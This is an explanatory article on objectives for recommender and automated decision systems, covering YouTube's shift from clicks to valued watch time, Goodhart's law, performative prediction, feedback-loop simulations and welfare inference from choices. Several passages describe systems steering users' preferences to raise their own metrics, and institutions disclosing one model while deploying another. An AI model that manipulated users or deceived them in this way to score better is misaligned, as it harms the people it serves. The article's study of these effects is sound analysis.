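# Choosing objectives for automated decision systems that shape the behaviour they measure

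## What the system measures, what it changes, and what it is meant to improve

Software now chooses what people see when they make a large share of their everyday decisions. A video service ranks clips, a shop sorts its products and sets its prices, a lender's model selects who is offered credit, a navigation app suggests a route, a tutoring program selects the next exercise, and a chat assistant composes an answer. A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular person, often without a request from them. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo and Ferragina, 2024) reviews the effects of these systems in social media, online retail, urban mapping and generative AI.

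Engineers usually build an automated decision system by choosing a quantity, called the objective, and tuning the software to make it as large as they can. A computer has to be able to calculate the objective, so it usually comes from what people do (click, buy, repay, stay) or what they say when asked. But the software also changes what people do and say. Suppose viewers who used to spend forty minutes a day on a video service now spend sixty. The measured time would be the same whether they had found better videos, kept watching because the next clip starts by itself, or grown fond of whatever the service has most of.

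A designer who lists only what a system should avoid still has to decide what it should aim for. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that a rule against false news leaves open which true stories should come first. If engagement (recorded use, such as clicks, replies and viewing time) is the wrong thing to maximise, the designer has to choose another objective to replace it.

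### Welfare, measure and objective in a video feed

YouTube's home page is a useful example because the company has explained it several times over the years. YouTube says on its support pages that the recommendation system aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. Both goals relate to viewers' welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them, though satisfaction with videos is at most a part of it.

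YouTube cannot measure viewers' welfare directly, so it uses a substitute, which it has changed more than once. In an account published in 2021, the company describes learning in 2011 that a click does not mean a person watched the video. For example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage might click on a promising thumbnail and find someone in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added viewing time to the signals it used, and views immediately fell by 20%. Although this was a serious loss by the old measure, the company kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value. It later decided that viewing time was also flawed, since people regret some of the hours they spend watching, and it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

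That account comes from YouTube itself, which also had commercial reasons to switch to viewing time. In a post explaining the change, the company compared its audience's viewing with the several hours of television the average household watched each day and concluded that it had a lot of growing to do.

The objective is a third thing, distinct from both the welfare and the measures. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) set out how a feed typically arrives at it. For every candidate item the software estimates how likely the person is to click, watch to the end, like, comment or ignore. It combines those estimates into one ranking score, and the items with the highest scores become the feed. A very simple score might be

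score = expected minutes watched + *b* × probability of a like,

where *b* is a weight that the designer picks. Take two clips, with invented numbers. The first has an expected viewing time of six minutes and a 5% chance of a like; the second has four minutes and 10%. With *b* at 10 the first clip wins, by 6.5 to 5. With *b* at 60 the second wins, by 10 to 9. The measures have not moved, and neither has anyone's welfare, yet the viewer gets a different video.

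Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value", and that the weights given to metrics vary between people and for the same person over time, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He said the aim is long-term value to the user, judged by whether people feel that the platform delivered and whether they come back, though coming back is itself another measure.

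### Choices and valuations

Nearly all the measures in use are either observed choices or stated valuations. With observed choices, the observer infers that a person prefers the option they took, which economists call revealed preference. Stated valuations come from asking the person directly, and can be ratings, survey answers or sums of money. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note a weakness in each: people are not perfectly rational choosers, and their answers can be dishonest or can depend on the wording of the question.

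Designers still have good reasons to use people's choices. Choices are easy to collect, because the service already logs them. They also differ from person to person, so the designer can tailor recommendations instead of showing everyone the same popular videos, as YouTube did in its early days. And they seem to spare the designer from dictating what is good for other people, which few engineers have the standing or the wish to do. This last advantage is only partial, since YouTube declines to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though some viewers may report being very satisfied with them.

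In practice, a system can use both stated valuations and observed choices. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in a random share of viewing sessions, that asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as true interests were true interests according to viewers' answers. A model trained on those answers raised the share to 63.2%, and its predictions now enter the ranking formula, so stated valuations help to choose the videos. But Meta presents the change as a success largely because engagement and retention, which are observed choices, rose. High survey ratings rose too, by 5.4%, though the survey asks whether videos match viewers' interests, not whether viewers consider their time well spent.

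A platform that cares only about its users' welfare can still harm them by raising engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a platform, which sees only engagement, and users who sometimes choose on impulse what they would rather not have. In this model, raising engagement makes users better off with some kinds of content and worse off with others. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of real viewing data from Netflix, estimates how much viewing the recommendations add but makes no precise claims about consumers' welfare, because the mechanisms behind the extra viewing could have different welfare interpretations.

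### Five ways a recorded choice can change

A recorded choice may change after a system goes into use for at least five reasons, and these have very different implications for welfare.

The simplest way a system can change behaviour is to change the options people see. A navigation app lists three routes out of dozens, and the driver takes the first. If the app drops the coast road from its list, the driver will take that road less often, even though they like the sea as much as before.

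The system may instead change what the person knows or believes. For example, a shop may print a higher "former" price on a product, and sales go up because buyers think they have found a bargain. Information can also help people, including information about themselves. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people as learning what they like from what they consume. They learn the most by trying each good by itself. If a meal service always sends the fish with the same sauce, the customer cannot tell which of the two they dislike, and a seller who controls the pairings can prevent the customer from correcting a mistaken belief.

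A system can also change behaviour by forming habits. If a tutoring program has a hint button and sets a run of exercises that are slightly too hard, after a few weeks a pupil may press the button before reading the question. The log will then show many requests for hints, even though the pupil might well say, if asked, that they would rather work things out.

People also act strategically to influence the system. A borrower hears that a lender's model favours low card balances, pays the card off the day before the reporting date and runs the debt up again the day after. The balance on file improves, but the borrower is no more able to repay than before. Users of feeds do something similar. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups who agree to give positive ratings to items they would honestly rate at zero, to steer what the algorithm promotes. If the platform's payoff is the total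 of all reported ratings, the false ratings leave the platform better off than honest ones would, so it has little reason to find and remove them.

Finally, the preference itself may change, so that the person wants something different even with the same options and information. A good tutoring program might lead a pupil who hated algebra to enjoy it, a change few parents would object to. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences shape behaviour, but that behaviour also often comes first and gives rise to new preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews supporting evidence that, after making a choice, people often come to value what they chose more highly and what they rejected less. The effect appears most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for most people seeing a clip or product for the first time.

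In principle, one can tell these causes of changed behaviour apart by removing them one at a time. An experimenter could show the driver every route, give the shopper the true price history, interrupt the pupil's routine for a month, or convince the borrower that nobody is scoring their behaviour. Any change that persists through all of these tests may be a real shift in preference. A click log contains none of these comparisons. Even a careful experimenter will struggle with some cases, because a listener who discovers a long-standing taste for jazz behaves much like one who acquires it.

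### Goodhart's law, and why this case is worse

Writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Photons = Tokens*, 2026). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this into the version most people know, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

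Designers choose a measure because, in past data, it rose and fell with the thing they wanted to improve. When software searches millions of items for the highest scores, it finds some items that are good and others whose scores overstate their quality. The harder it searches, the more the second group can matter. By YouTube's own account, for example, its ranking by views rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks over videos that people went on to watch.

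Whether a measure fails entirely or only partly depends on its errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for a measure that differs from the true goal by a random discrepancy. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, pushing the measure up remains useful (benign Goodhart). As extreme discrepancies become more common, pushing harder first stops helping (weak Goodhart) and can then make the expected outcome worse (strong Goodhart). Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency, and knowing something about the errors helps a designer judge the danger.

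All of this assumes that the goal stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it. A landlord who is paid according to a thermometer reading can hold a match under the bulb, but the room stays cold, and a tenant can prove it with a second thermometer. A system that shapes behaviour can also change the people whose responses are used to check it. After a year of one kind of video, a viewer may click on it more, watch it for longer and rate it more highly in a survey. The clicks and ratings will then agree, but this tells the designer very little, because the system may have influenced both. The model can even reach a stable point, where it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, but that fit does not imply that anyone is better off.

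A recommender system can shift users' preferences without anyone at the company intending it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that training a recommender to optimize for results many steps ahead creates an incentive to manipulate users' preferences through the choice of content. It adds that systems that optimize for immediate results can also cause systematic and undesirable shifts, so shortening the horizon does not fully solve the problem.

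### The missing link between preference, choice and welfare

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that the usual justification for recommender systems is badly undertheorised and defective. The justification is that people's choices reveal their preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes them better off, so a system that predicts choices well benefits its users. This ranks outcomes by people's welfare and treats preference satisfaction as the test of welfare, but according to the paper, recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences bear on welfare, and relies instead on older economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

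Four of the five kinds of change (missing options, false beliefs, habits and strategies) undermine the first step of the defence, because the choice is no longer a reliable sign of the preference. The fifth, a preference shift, undermines the second step. The person may truly want what they now get, but it is unclear whether satisfying a want that the system produced counts as a benefit. The defence can also fail where nothing has changed. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that two people who visit the same places can differ a good deal in how they weigh the journey against the enjoyment, so a system that matches people by their behaviour may recommend a trip that is not worth the travel for one of them.

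Khosrowi and Beck's criticism applies to most of the field, but there are exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues separate choice from welfare in their model, and Stray and colleagues work from a long list of values, of which usefulness is only one. Lacking a theory of welfare also doesn't prove that recommendations do harm, since people pick good restaurants for their friends without one. The lack becomes a problem when measures conflict. If a change to the feed raises viewing time but lowers ratings, a designer with no view of how either relates to welfare has no grounds for choosing between them, and will probably go with whichever the company already reports.

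Anyone choosing an objective has several questions to settle before writing a formula. The first is how far the system shapes its own data, since a log that mostly reflects the system's own influence is poor evidence of anything else. The next is what choices, ratings, survey answers and sums of money show about welfare. Where preferences have changed, someone must also decide whether to count the earlier taste, the later one or some corrected version, and the competing answers differ widely. If the resulting formula rewards changing people, the designer has to limit that reward. Chat assistants that companies tune on users' ratings raise all of these problems together. Testing starts before release and has to continue afterwards, because the people using the system a year later may not want the same things as the people in the first trial.

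## Measuring how far the system shapes its own data

A bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower then defaults, the bank records a correct prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this simplified case to introduce a theory of predictions that change what they predict. Acting on a prediction can make it come true, as in this case, or make it false, as when an app shows that a road is clear and drivers fill it.

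Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economists could not forecast an economy from theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect as long as outcomes respond to the forecast without sudden jumps, a condition that still causes difficulties in the modern theory.

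### From a model to the data it produces

Engineers normally train a model by looking for the version with the lowest average loss (a measure of how far its predictions miss) on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed source. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. The distribution map is the rule that matches each θ to its D(θ). For a video service, D(θ) would cover everything viewers do while feed θ is running, without separating the feed's effects on their options, habits and tastes.

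Each model then has a performative risk, which is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ).

"The best model" can mean either a stable point or a performative optimum. A stable point is a model that performs better than any other on the data its own deployment produces. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, so to find one, an engineer has to score each candidate on the data it would produce if deployed.

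A company can check fairly easily whether it has reached a stable point by collecting current data, retraining, and seeing whether it gets the same model. Checking for an optimum is much harder because the company would need to know how people would have behaved under every other model, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The data a company collects at a stable point never contradict its model, even if a different model would do better.

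The basic theory also assumes that people respond to a model in the same way however long it has been running and whatever came before it. This is a serious limitation here, because habits and acquired tastes build up over time. Researchers have extended the theory to populations that change gradually, but the best-known results rely on the original assumption.

### A forecast that changes what people pick

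Suppose a service forecasts the chance *t* that a person will pick an item, and displays the item more prominently when *t* is higher. If the true chance is then 0.2 + 0.4*t*, a forecast of 0 leads to a true chance of 20% and a forecast of 1 leads to 60%.

The service starts by forecasting 0 and finds that 20% of people pick the item. It retrains on those data and forecasts 0.2, which raises the true chance to 0.28. The next two forecasts are 0.28 and 0.312, and later ones settle at one third. At this stable point, the true chance is also one third, so retraining returns the same forecast. The team running the service would probably be pleased, since the forecast is correct on average and the metrics have stopped moving.

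The forecast does not have the lowest possible error, though. Count a pick as 1 and anything else as 0, and let *p* be the true chance. The mean squared error of the forecast is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *t*)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the choice is, and the second how far the forecast is from the true chance. At the stable point the second part is zero and the total is 0.222. If the service always forecasts 0, the parts are 0.16 and 0.04, for a total of 0.20. That forecast is wrong, since one person in five still picks the item, but its error is lower because it makes picking rarer and so easier to predict. Replacing *p* with 0.2 + 0.4*t* reduces the total to 0.2 + 0.2*t*², which is smallest at *t* = 0, so forecasting 0 is the performative optimum.

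| Forecast | True chance of picking | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (performative optimum) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 (stable point) | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to fit. Suppose the service switches its forecast from one third to 0. On the present data the new forecast is worse, with an error of 0.333 instead of 0.222. People then respond to the change and the error falls by 0.133 to 0.20, so the entire improvement comes from steering.

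None of these figures depends on whether picking the item is good for anyone. If the item is a free eye test that would benefit everyone who takes it, a forecast of 1 serves people best, even though it has the highest error of the three. If the item is a ruinously expensive loan, a forecast of 0 serves them best. Settled metrics show only that retraining no longer changes the model, and a low error shows only that the forecast is close to what people do, so neither is evidence that people are better off.

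Kehrenberg and colleagues describe warning systems that some American school districts use to predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can help them. When the help works, the pupil graduates and the prediction is wrong. A district that judged its system by accuracy alone would therefore count these successes as errors.

Steering can also widen the differences between people. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) adapt an example by Perdomo and colleagues to lending. A bank's model forecasts a repayment chance of 0.5 + θ for the stronger of two groups of applicants and 0.5 − θ for the weaker. The true chances are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is the difference that would exist anyway and ε is the strength of the model's effect. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable point is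 θ = 0.25 and the performative optimum is θ = 0.33. Moving from the first to the second cuts the bank's mean squared error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, but lowers the weaker group's chance of repaying from 25% to 23.3%. The bank's predictions improve because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes the true difference larger.

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining on whatever came in last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable point if

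ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. If each set of data were a pile of earth, the distance moved would be the least shovelling needed to turn one pile into the other. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point. When γ is large, the loss has a well-defined minimum that small changes in the data cannot move far. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. When β is small, a shift in the data can have only a small effect on the model.

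In other words, the data and the model must respond weakly enough to each other that each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the last. In the forecasting example, ε is 0.4. Squared error has a γ of 2 and a β of 2, so γ/β is 1, which is greater than ε, and the condition holds. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to one third by εβ/γ, which is 0.4.

All parts of the condition matter. For example, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a loss that is smooth but not strongly convex, in which the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same ratio is a threshold for gradient descent, a common method of improving a model in small steps. Below the threshold, gradient descent can always reach the stable point, and at or above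 it there are cases where it never does. In the paper's experiments, releasing the updated model after every new data point generally worked better when the performative effect was weak, and collecting more data between releases worked better when it was strong.

A stable point can also be the optimum. In an example from the same paper, drivers avoid a route when an app forecasts a slow journey. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 shortens the actual trip by a quarter of a minute. If the app forecasts 38 minutes on a rainy day, enough drivers stay away that the trip takes 38 minutes, and no other forecast would be more accurate.

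More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every performative optimum, where *L* is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. This bound is useful when ε is tiny, but in the forecasting example it is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual gap is a third. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also cite work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining ended far from the optimum, or never settled, under simple and realistic shifts, particularly when data were limited.

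The assumption about sensitivity fails when someone acts on a cutoff. In an invented example, a school helps any pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%, and pupils graduate 90% of the time with help and 40% without it. If the model forecasts 40%, the school helps, and 90% graduate. The retrained model then forecasts 90%, so the school stops helping, and the rate drops back to 40%. Retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever because no stable point exists.

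Doctors who treat everyone above a certain risk create the same kind of jump. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the old restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Their solution, first proposed in their earlier paper, is to let the institution choose at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data the mixture produces. The earlier paper showed how to find such a mixture, but its method could take an enormous number of releases, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. The new method needs about *d* × log(1/δ) releases, where *d* is the number of settings in the model and δ is the departure from perfect stability that the institution will accept. It works however people respond, including in jumps.

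This is a large theoretical advance, and no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. But the number of releases grows with the number of settings, and modern recommenders can have millions of settings. The theorem also requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

Stability also remains a poor guide to welfare. In the school example, the system can use a very nearly stable mixture, forecasting 49% one time in five, which triggers help, and 50% the rest of the time. Half the pupils graduate, and no single forecast would fit the pooled results noticeably better. But the school helps only a fifth of its pupils, and helping all of them would raise the graduation rate to 90%.

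### Loops in simulated recommenders

The theory treats the distribution map as a black box, but simulations of recommenders model how it works by using invented users, whose true preferences the researcher knows.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user has fixed preferences, knows most of an item's value to them, and is more likely to choose items near the top of the list. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranks items at random and an ideal one that ranks them by their true value to each user. They trained each recommender either once, or at every step on all the choices so far, including those influenced by its earlier recommendations. They call this mixing of preference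 and influence "algorithmic confounding".

The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers used the ideal recommender as the comparison. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the difference then faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in value to the users. Users whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's also tended to get less value.

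Users' preferences stay fixed in this model. A company that saw such a narrowing in its logs might conclude that its users' tastes had become more alike, when only what the system showed them had changed.

The same confounding affects tests on past data. Engineers often hold back part of a log and check how well a new recommender predicts it. Chaney and colleagues point out that if an older recommender shaped the log, the test favours new systems that resemble the old one. Their example is MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose public data is widely used in research. MovieLens relies on collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, so other systems that use it will probably do well on MovieLens data. The situation is common, because nearly all large commercial recommenders use the technique in some form, according to *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based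 Recommendation Systems* (2020). In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to offset the recommender's influence could increase value to users and reduce the excess similarity. They advise companies at least to record what the system recommended alongside what people chose.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assume the opposite, that users' interests do change. In their simulation, a recommender shows a user five items at a time. Clicking on a typical item raises the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and passing it over lowers that interest by the same amount. The amount varies between items, and for some items the direction is reversed. They call the process degenerate if the user's interests eventually move arbitrarily far from where they started, so that the user almost always clicks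 on some items and almost never clicks on others.

One study compared five recommenders, all of which eventually pushed users' interests to extremes. The fastest always showed the items whose appeal grew most with exposure, and it also collected the most clicks in the long run. The second fastest had perfect information about the user's current interests and always showed the favourites. Two standard algorithms that sometimes show items of uncertain appeal were slower, and random recommendation was slowest. Better prediction therefore sped up the move to extremes. Adding random variation to an accurate recommender did not reliably slow it, because the variation could uncover the most habit-forming items sooner.

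Jiang and colleagues suggest steadily enlarging the catalogue so that the service can limit how often it shows any one item. That might work for individual videos, but it would do less if a user is interested in a whole category, such as gambling, because each new video in the category could still reinforce that interest. The model doesn't capture this effect because it treats items as independent of one another.

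Later work has mostly refined the simulations. *T-RECS* (2021) is a general simulation tool that includes a new implementation of the model by Chaney and colleagues. *Emergent instabilities in algorithmic feedback loops* uses a teacher-student design, in which one model generates the simulated choices and a second model, trained on those choices, makes the recommendations. Such simulations can show what would follow if people behaved in a given way, but they cannot establish that people do behave that way. Jiang and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on real users as conflicting. They cite a MovieLens study in which the films recommended to people, and the films they engaged with, became less varied over time, and a Facebook study in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the ranking did.

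We would expect viewing to narrow whether viewers' preferences are fixed, as Chaney and colleagues assume, or their interests shift, as Jiang and colleagues assume. Measuring how much of the narrowing is due to the system requires changing the system and observing the effect.

### Estimating a system's influence

Performative power measures how far a company could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it by taking each change the company could make and averaging, over all users, how far each user's data would move in response. Performative power is the largest of these averages.

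Suppose a video service could move football clips from the top of the feed to tenth place. If it did, one viewer would watch 10 minutes less a day, another 5 minutes more, a third 1 minute less, and a fourth the same amount. The average size of these changes is 4 minutes, so the service's power over daily viewing time is at least 4 minutes. Increases and decreases both count because power measures how far the service can change people's viewing, regardless of whether the change is good for them.

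A company's performative power also limits how far it can steer people. A company with none can only learn what people already do, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price for wheat. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopoly has the most power, personalisation increases it, and good alternatives for users reduce it. Two companies with perfectly interchangeable services have none in this model, though few real services are that interchangeable.

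To estimate influence from data, a company needs variation in what it shows that is unrelated to who sees it. In the forecasting example, if the service always forecasts one third, a third of people will pick the item, and the company will learn nothing about what would happen under another forecast. Suppose the company instead assigns people at random to forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5, and the true picking rates are 28% and 40%. Raising the forecast by 0.3 raises the rate by 0.12, which is 0.4 per unit of forecast and gives the formula 0.2 + 0.4*t*. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.07, and with 10,000, about 0.02. If the relationship is a straight line, the company can use the formula to calculate the stable point, the performative optimum and the effect of any other forecast without trying it on anyone.

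This calculation is seldom possible from ordinary logs. A personalised service forecasts high chances for enthusiasts, who would often have picked the item anyway, so simply comparing outcomes under high and low forecasts overstates the service's effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the forecast as one more input when modelling the outcome. The method requires a record of the company's forecasts and is reliable when those forecasts contained suitable random variation. It can also work without randomness, for example when forecasts take only a few distinct values, but the guarantees no longer hold if the forecast varies smoothly and depends entirely on the person's characteristics.

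The company also has to record what people saw, because people respond to the system they believe they face. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study institutions that disclose one model and use another, such as an airline that shows one price on a comparison site and charges a different one at booking. They prove that an institution can do better by its own measure this way than at either the stable point or the performative optimum, and find that self-imposed penalties for deception do not adequately protect people. An analyst who paired the airline's sales with its booking prices alone would misjudge what had attracted customers.

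Even a well-run random test covers only the changes the company tries and the period it runs the test. A two-week test of a different feed may show how prominence affects clicks but miss a taste that takes a year to form, which is why some companies run long-run holdout experiments. Effects can also spread between people. If a navigation app sends 1% of drivers down a side street, they save time, but if it sends everyone, the street jams, and comparing drivers within the 1% test would not have predicted that. Group averages can also hide much of the influence, because gains and losses cancel out. In the football example, a perfect experiment would show average viewing down by 1.5 minutes a day, although individual viewers' habits had changed by an average of 4 minutes, up or down.

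## When observed choices are evidence of welfare

A viewer opens a video service, sees ten thumbnails and plays the third. Most people would infer that the viewer preferred that video to the other nine, and many would also infer that it was the best of the ten for them. The inference is reasonable if five things are true: the viewer saw the options that mattered; they understood those options; the page layout did not determine their choice; they were not acting against aims they would stand by on reflection; and they played the video because they wanted to watch it, not to influence what the service showed them next.

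Ordering soup in a familiar café is a choice that usually meets all five conditions. Choices made through a deployed system can fail all five, because the same company selects the options, arranges them and then learns from what people choose. Even a choice that meets all five shows only what the person wants at the time, which may be weak evidence of their welfare if the system has changed what they want.

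### Options that never reached the screen

People's choices show how they rank only the options they were offered. If a service shows someone only sitcoms and panel shows, their choices give no information about how they would rank documentaries.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model how this can happen to a service that tracks its figures carefully. On each visit the service offers two items, and the user takes one of them or does something else. A popular item is worth 1 on average to every user. A niche item is worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small share *p* of users and −1 to the rest, for an average of zero across users. All these values vary at random from visit to visit.

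When *p* is small enough, the service gets the most engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. Users then pick something on 84% of visits, which looks healthy. In the log, fans of niche items behave exactly like everyone else, because the service never offers them the items they would love.

The alternative is to start by offering one niche item and one popular item, then keep offering niche items to people who choose them and switch everyone else to popular ones. For a service that values the next visit almost as much as the current one (a discount factor of 0.99), Besbes and colleagues calculate that this policy would reduce engagement by 0.12% and raise users' average benefit by 53%. For a service that values only the current visit, it would reduce engagement by 10.6% and raise users' average benefit by 29%.

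The size of those gains depends heavily on the assumption that fans value niche items more the rarer the fans are. With one fan in a hundred, a niche item is worth 99 to that fan. Averaged over all users, this adds about 1 to a benefit of 1.86, which produces the 53% gain. If fans of rare content liked it only twice as much as the popular kind, the average gain would be tiny. It is easier to believe that the experiment reduces users' benefit very little, since a user who dislikes the unfamiliar item can still take the popular one beside it.

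People with unusual tastes can also lose out when a service aims only at welfare. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a service that tries to give each person the content they prefer but measures their preferences with some error. If the errors are symmetric between the majority and the minority, a taste shared by 10% of people gets at most 10% of the recommendations. If the measurements are pure noise, it gets none, because the best guess about any individual is that they belong to the majority. Errors that favour the minority can raise its share to as much as 20%, so a company can help by measuring minority tastes more accurately.

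### Options that people misjudge

People choose a video from its thumbnail and title, before they know what it contains. This was part of YouTube's early trouble with clicks. The usual fix is to give more weight to choices people make once they know more, such as finishing a video, keeping a pair of shoes or ordering the same meal again. These later choices are also imperfect evidence of welfare, since a video can run to the end because nobody stopped it.

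Misjudged costs are harder to detect because the person may never find out. Suppose a lending app offers £210 a month for 60 months or £320 a month for 36, and displays only the monthly payments. The longer loan costs £12,600 in total and the shorter one £11,520. Many borrowers will pick the longer loan, some because they need the lower payment and others because they have not worked out the total. The lender can roughly estimate the size of each group by showing the totals to a random half of applicants. If 70% choose the longer loan without the totals and 45% with them, at least a quarter of applicants misunderstood the cost when they chose, and the lender should learn from the choices of the applicants who saw the totals.

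This test works because the totals are plainly relevant to the decision. Other changes in presentation are harder to classify. Moving a video to the top of a list might inform viewers, if they reasonably believe the service puts its best guess first, or it might only save them scrolling.

### Choices that change with the presentation

Economists call a feature of how options are presented a frame if it affects the choice without affecting what the options are worth. Typical examples are defaults, list positions and the colour of a button. When people choose differently under different frames, an observer needs a way to decide what to conclude from their conflicting choices.

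Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule. Roughly, option *x* counts as better than option *y* for a person if that person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If a viewer picks a documentary over a prank clip when the two appear side by side, but picks the clip when it is at the top of the list, the rule leaves the pair unranked. If the same viewer picks the documentary over a reel of adverts however the page is arranged, the rule ranks the documentary above the adverts.

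Under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking has no cycles, so an analyst can use it to identify options that no other option beats. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling what people choose. In a later essay, Bernheim explains that the framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice because measuring well-being, or inferring it from choices, raises serious conceptual difficulties. People who think that welfare is how well a life goes, whatever the person chooses, can still use the rule to separate dependable evidence from the rest.

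The obvious objection is that conflicting choices may leave very few options ranked. Suppose a viewer ranks ten videos by how much they like them, but will choose whichever video is at the top of the page over any video up to three places higher in their ranking. The rule can then rank only 21 of the 45 pairs. If the top position can sway the viewer across gaps of up to six places, the rule can rank only 6 pairs. The more a system's layout can sway people's choices, the less this rule can establish about whether the system serves them.

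Establishing "never" also requires a lot of data. Most logs show each person making each choice under only one presentation, and a presentation that nobody has tried could overturn any ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel concede that the rule is "not universally discerning", but say that it can be refined in principled ways. One refinement is to discard choices that people made under a presentation known to have misled them. This can only remove conflicts between choices, so the ranking becomes fuller. But someone has to decide which presentations mislead, and a company whose revenue depends on autoplay is poorly placed to judge whether it misleads people.

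In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck use data on a whole population and begin with the people whose choices the frame does not change. Suppose a service randomly preselects a documentary or a sitcom as the next programme. When it preselects the documentary, 70% of viewers watch the documentary, and when it preselects the sitcom, 40% do. Assume that no one chooses a programme just because the other one was preselected. Then 40% of viewers watch the documentary either way, 30% watch the sitcom either way, and 30% watch whichever is preselected. Among the consistent viewers, 57% (40 out of 70) prefer the documentary.

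The method then estimates what the easily swayed viewers prefer from consistent viewers who resemble them. Suppose half the viewers are regulars and half are new:

| Viewers | Watch the documentary when preselected | Watch it when the sitcom is preselected | Share of consistent viewers who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| New | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| All, without adjustment | 70% | 40% | 57% |

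Most of the easily swayed viewers are new, and new viewers with consistent preferences lean strongly towards documentaries. If swayed viewers want what consistent viewers in their own group want, 62% of all viewers prefer the documentary.

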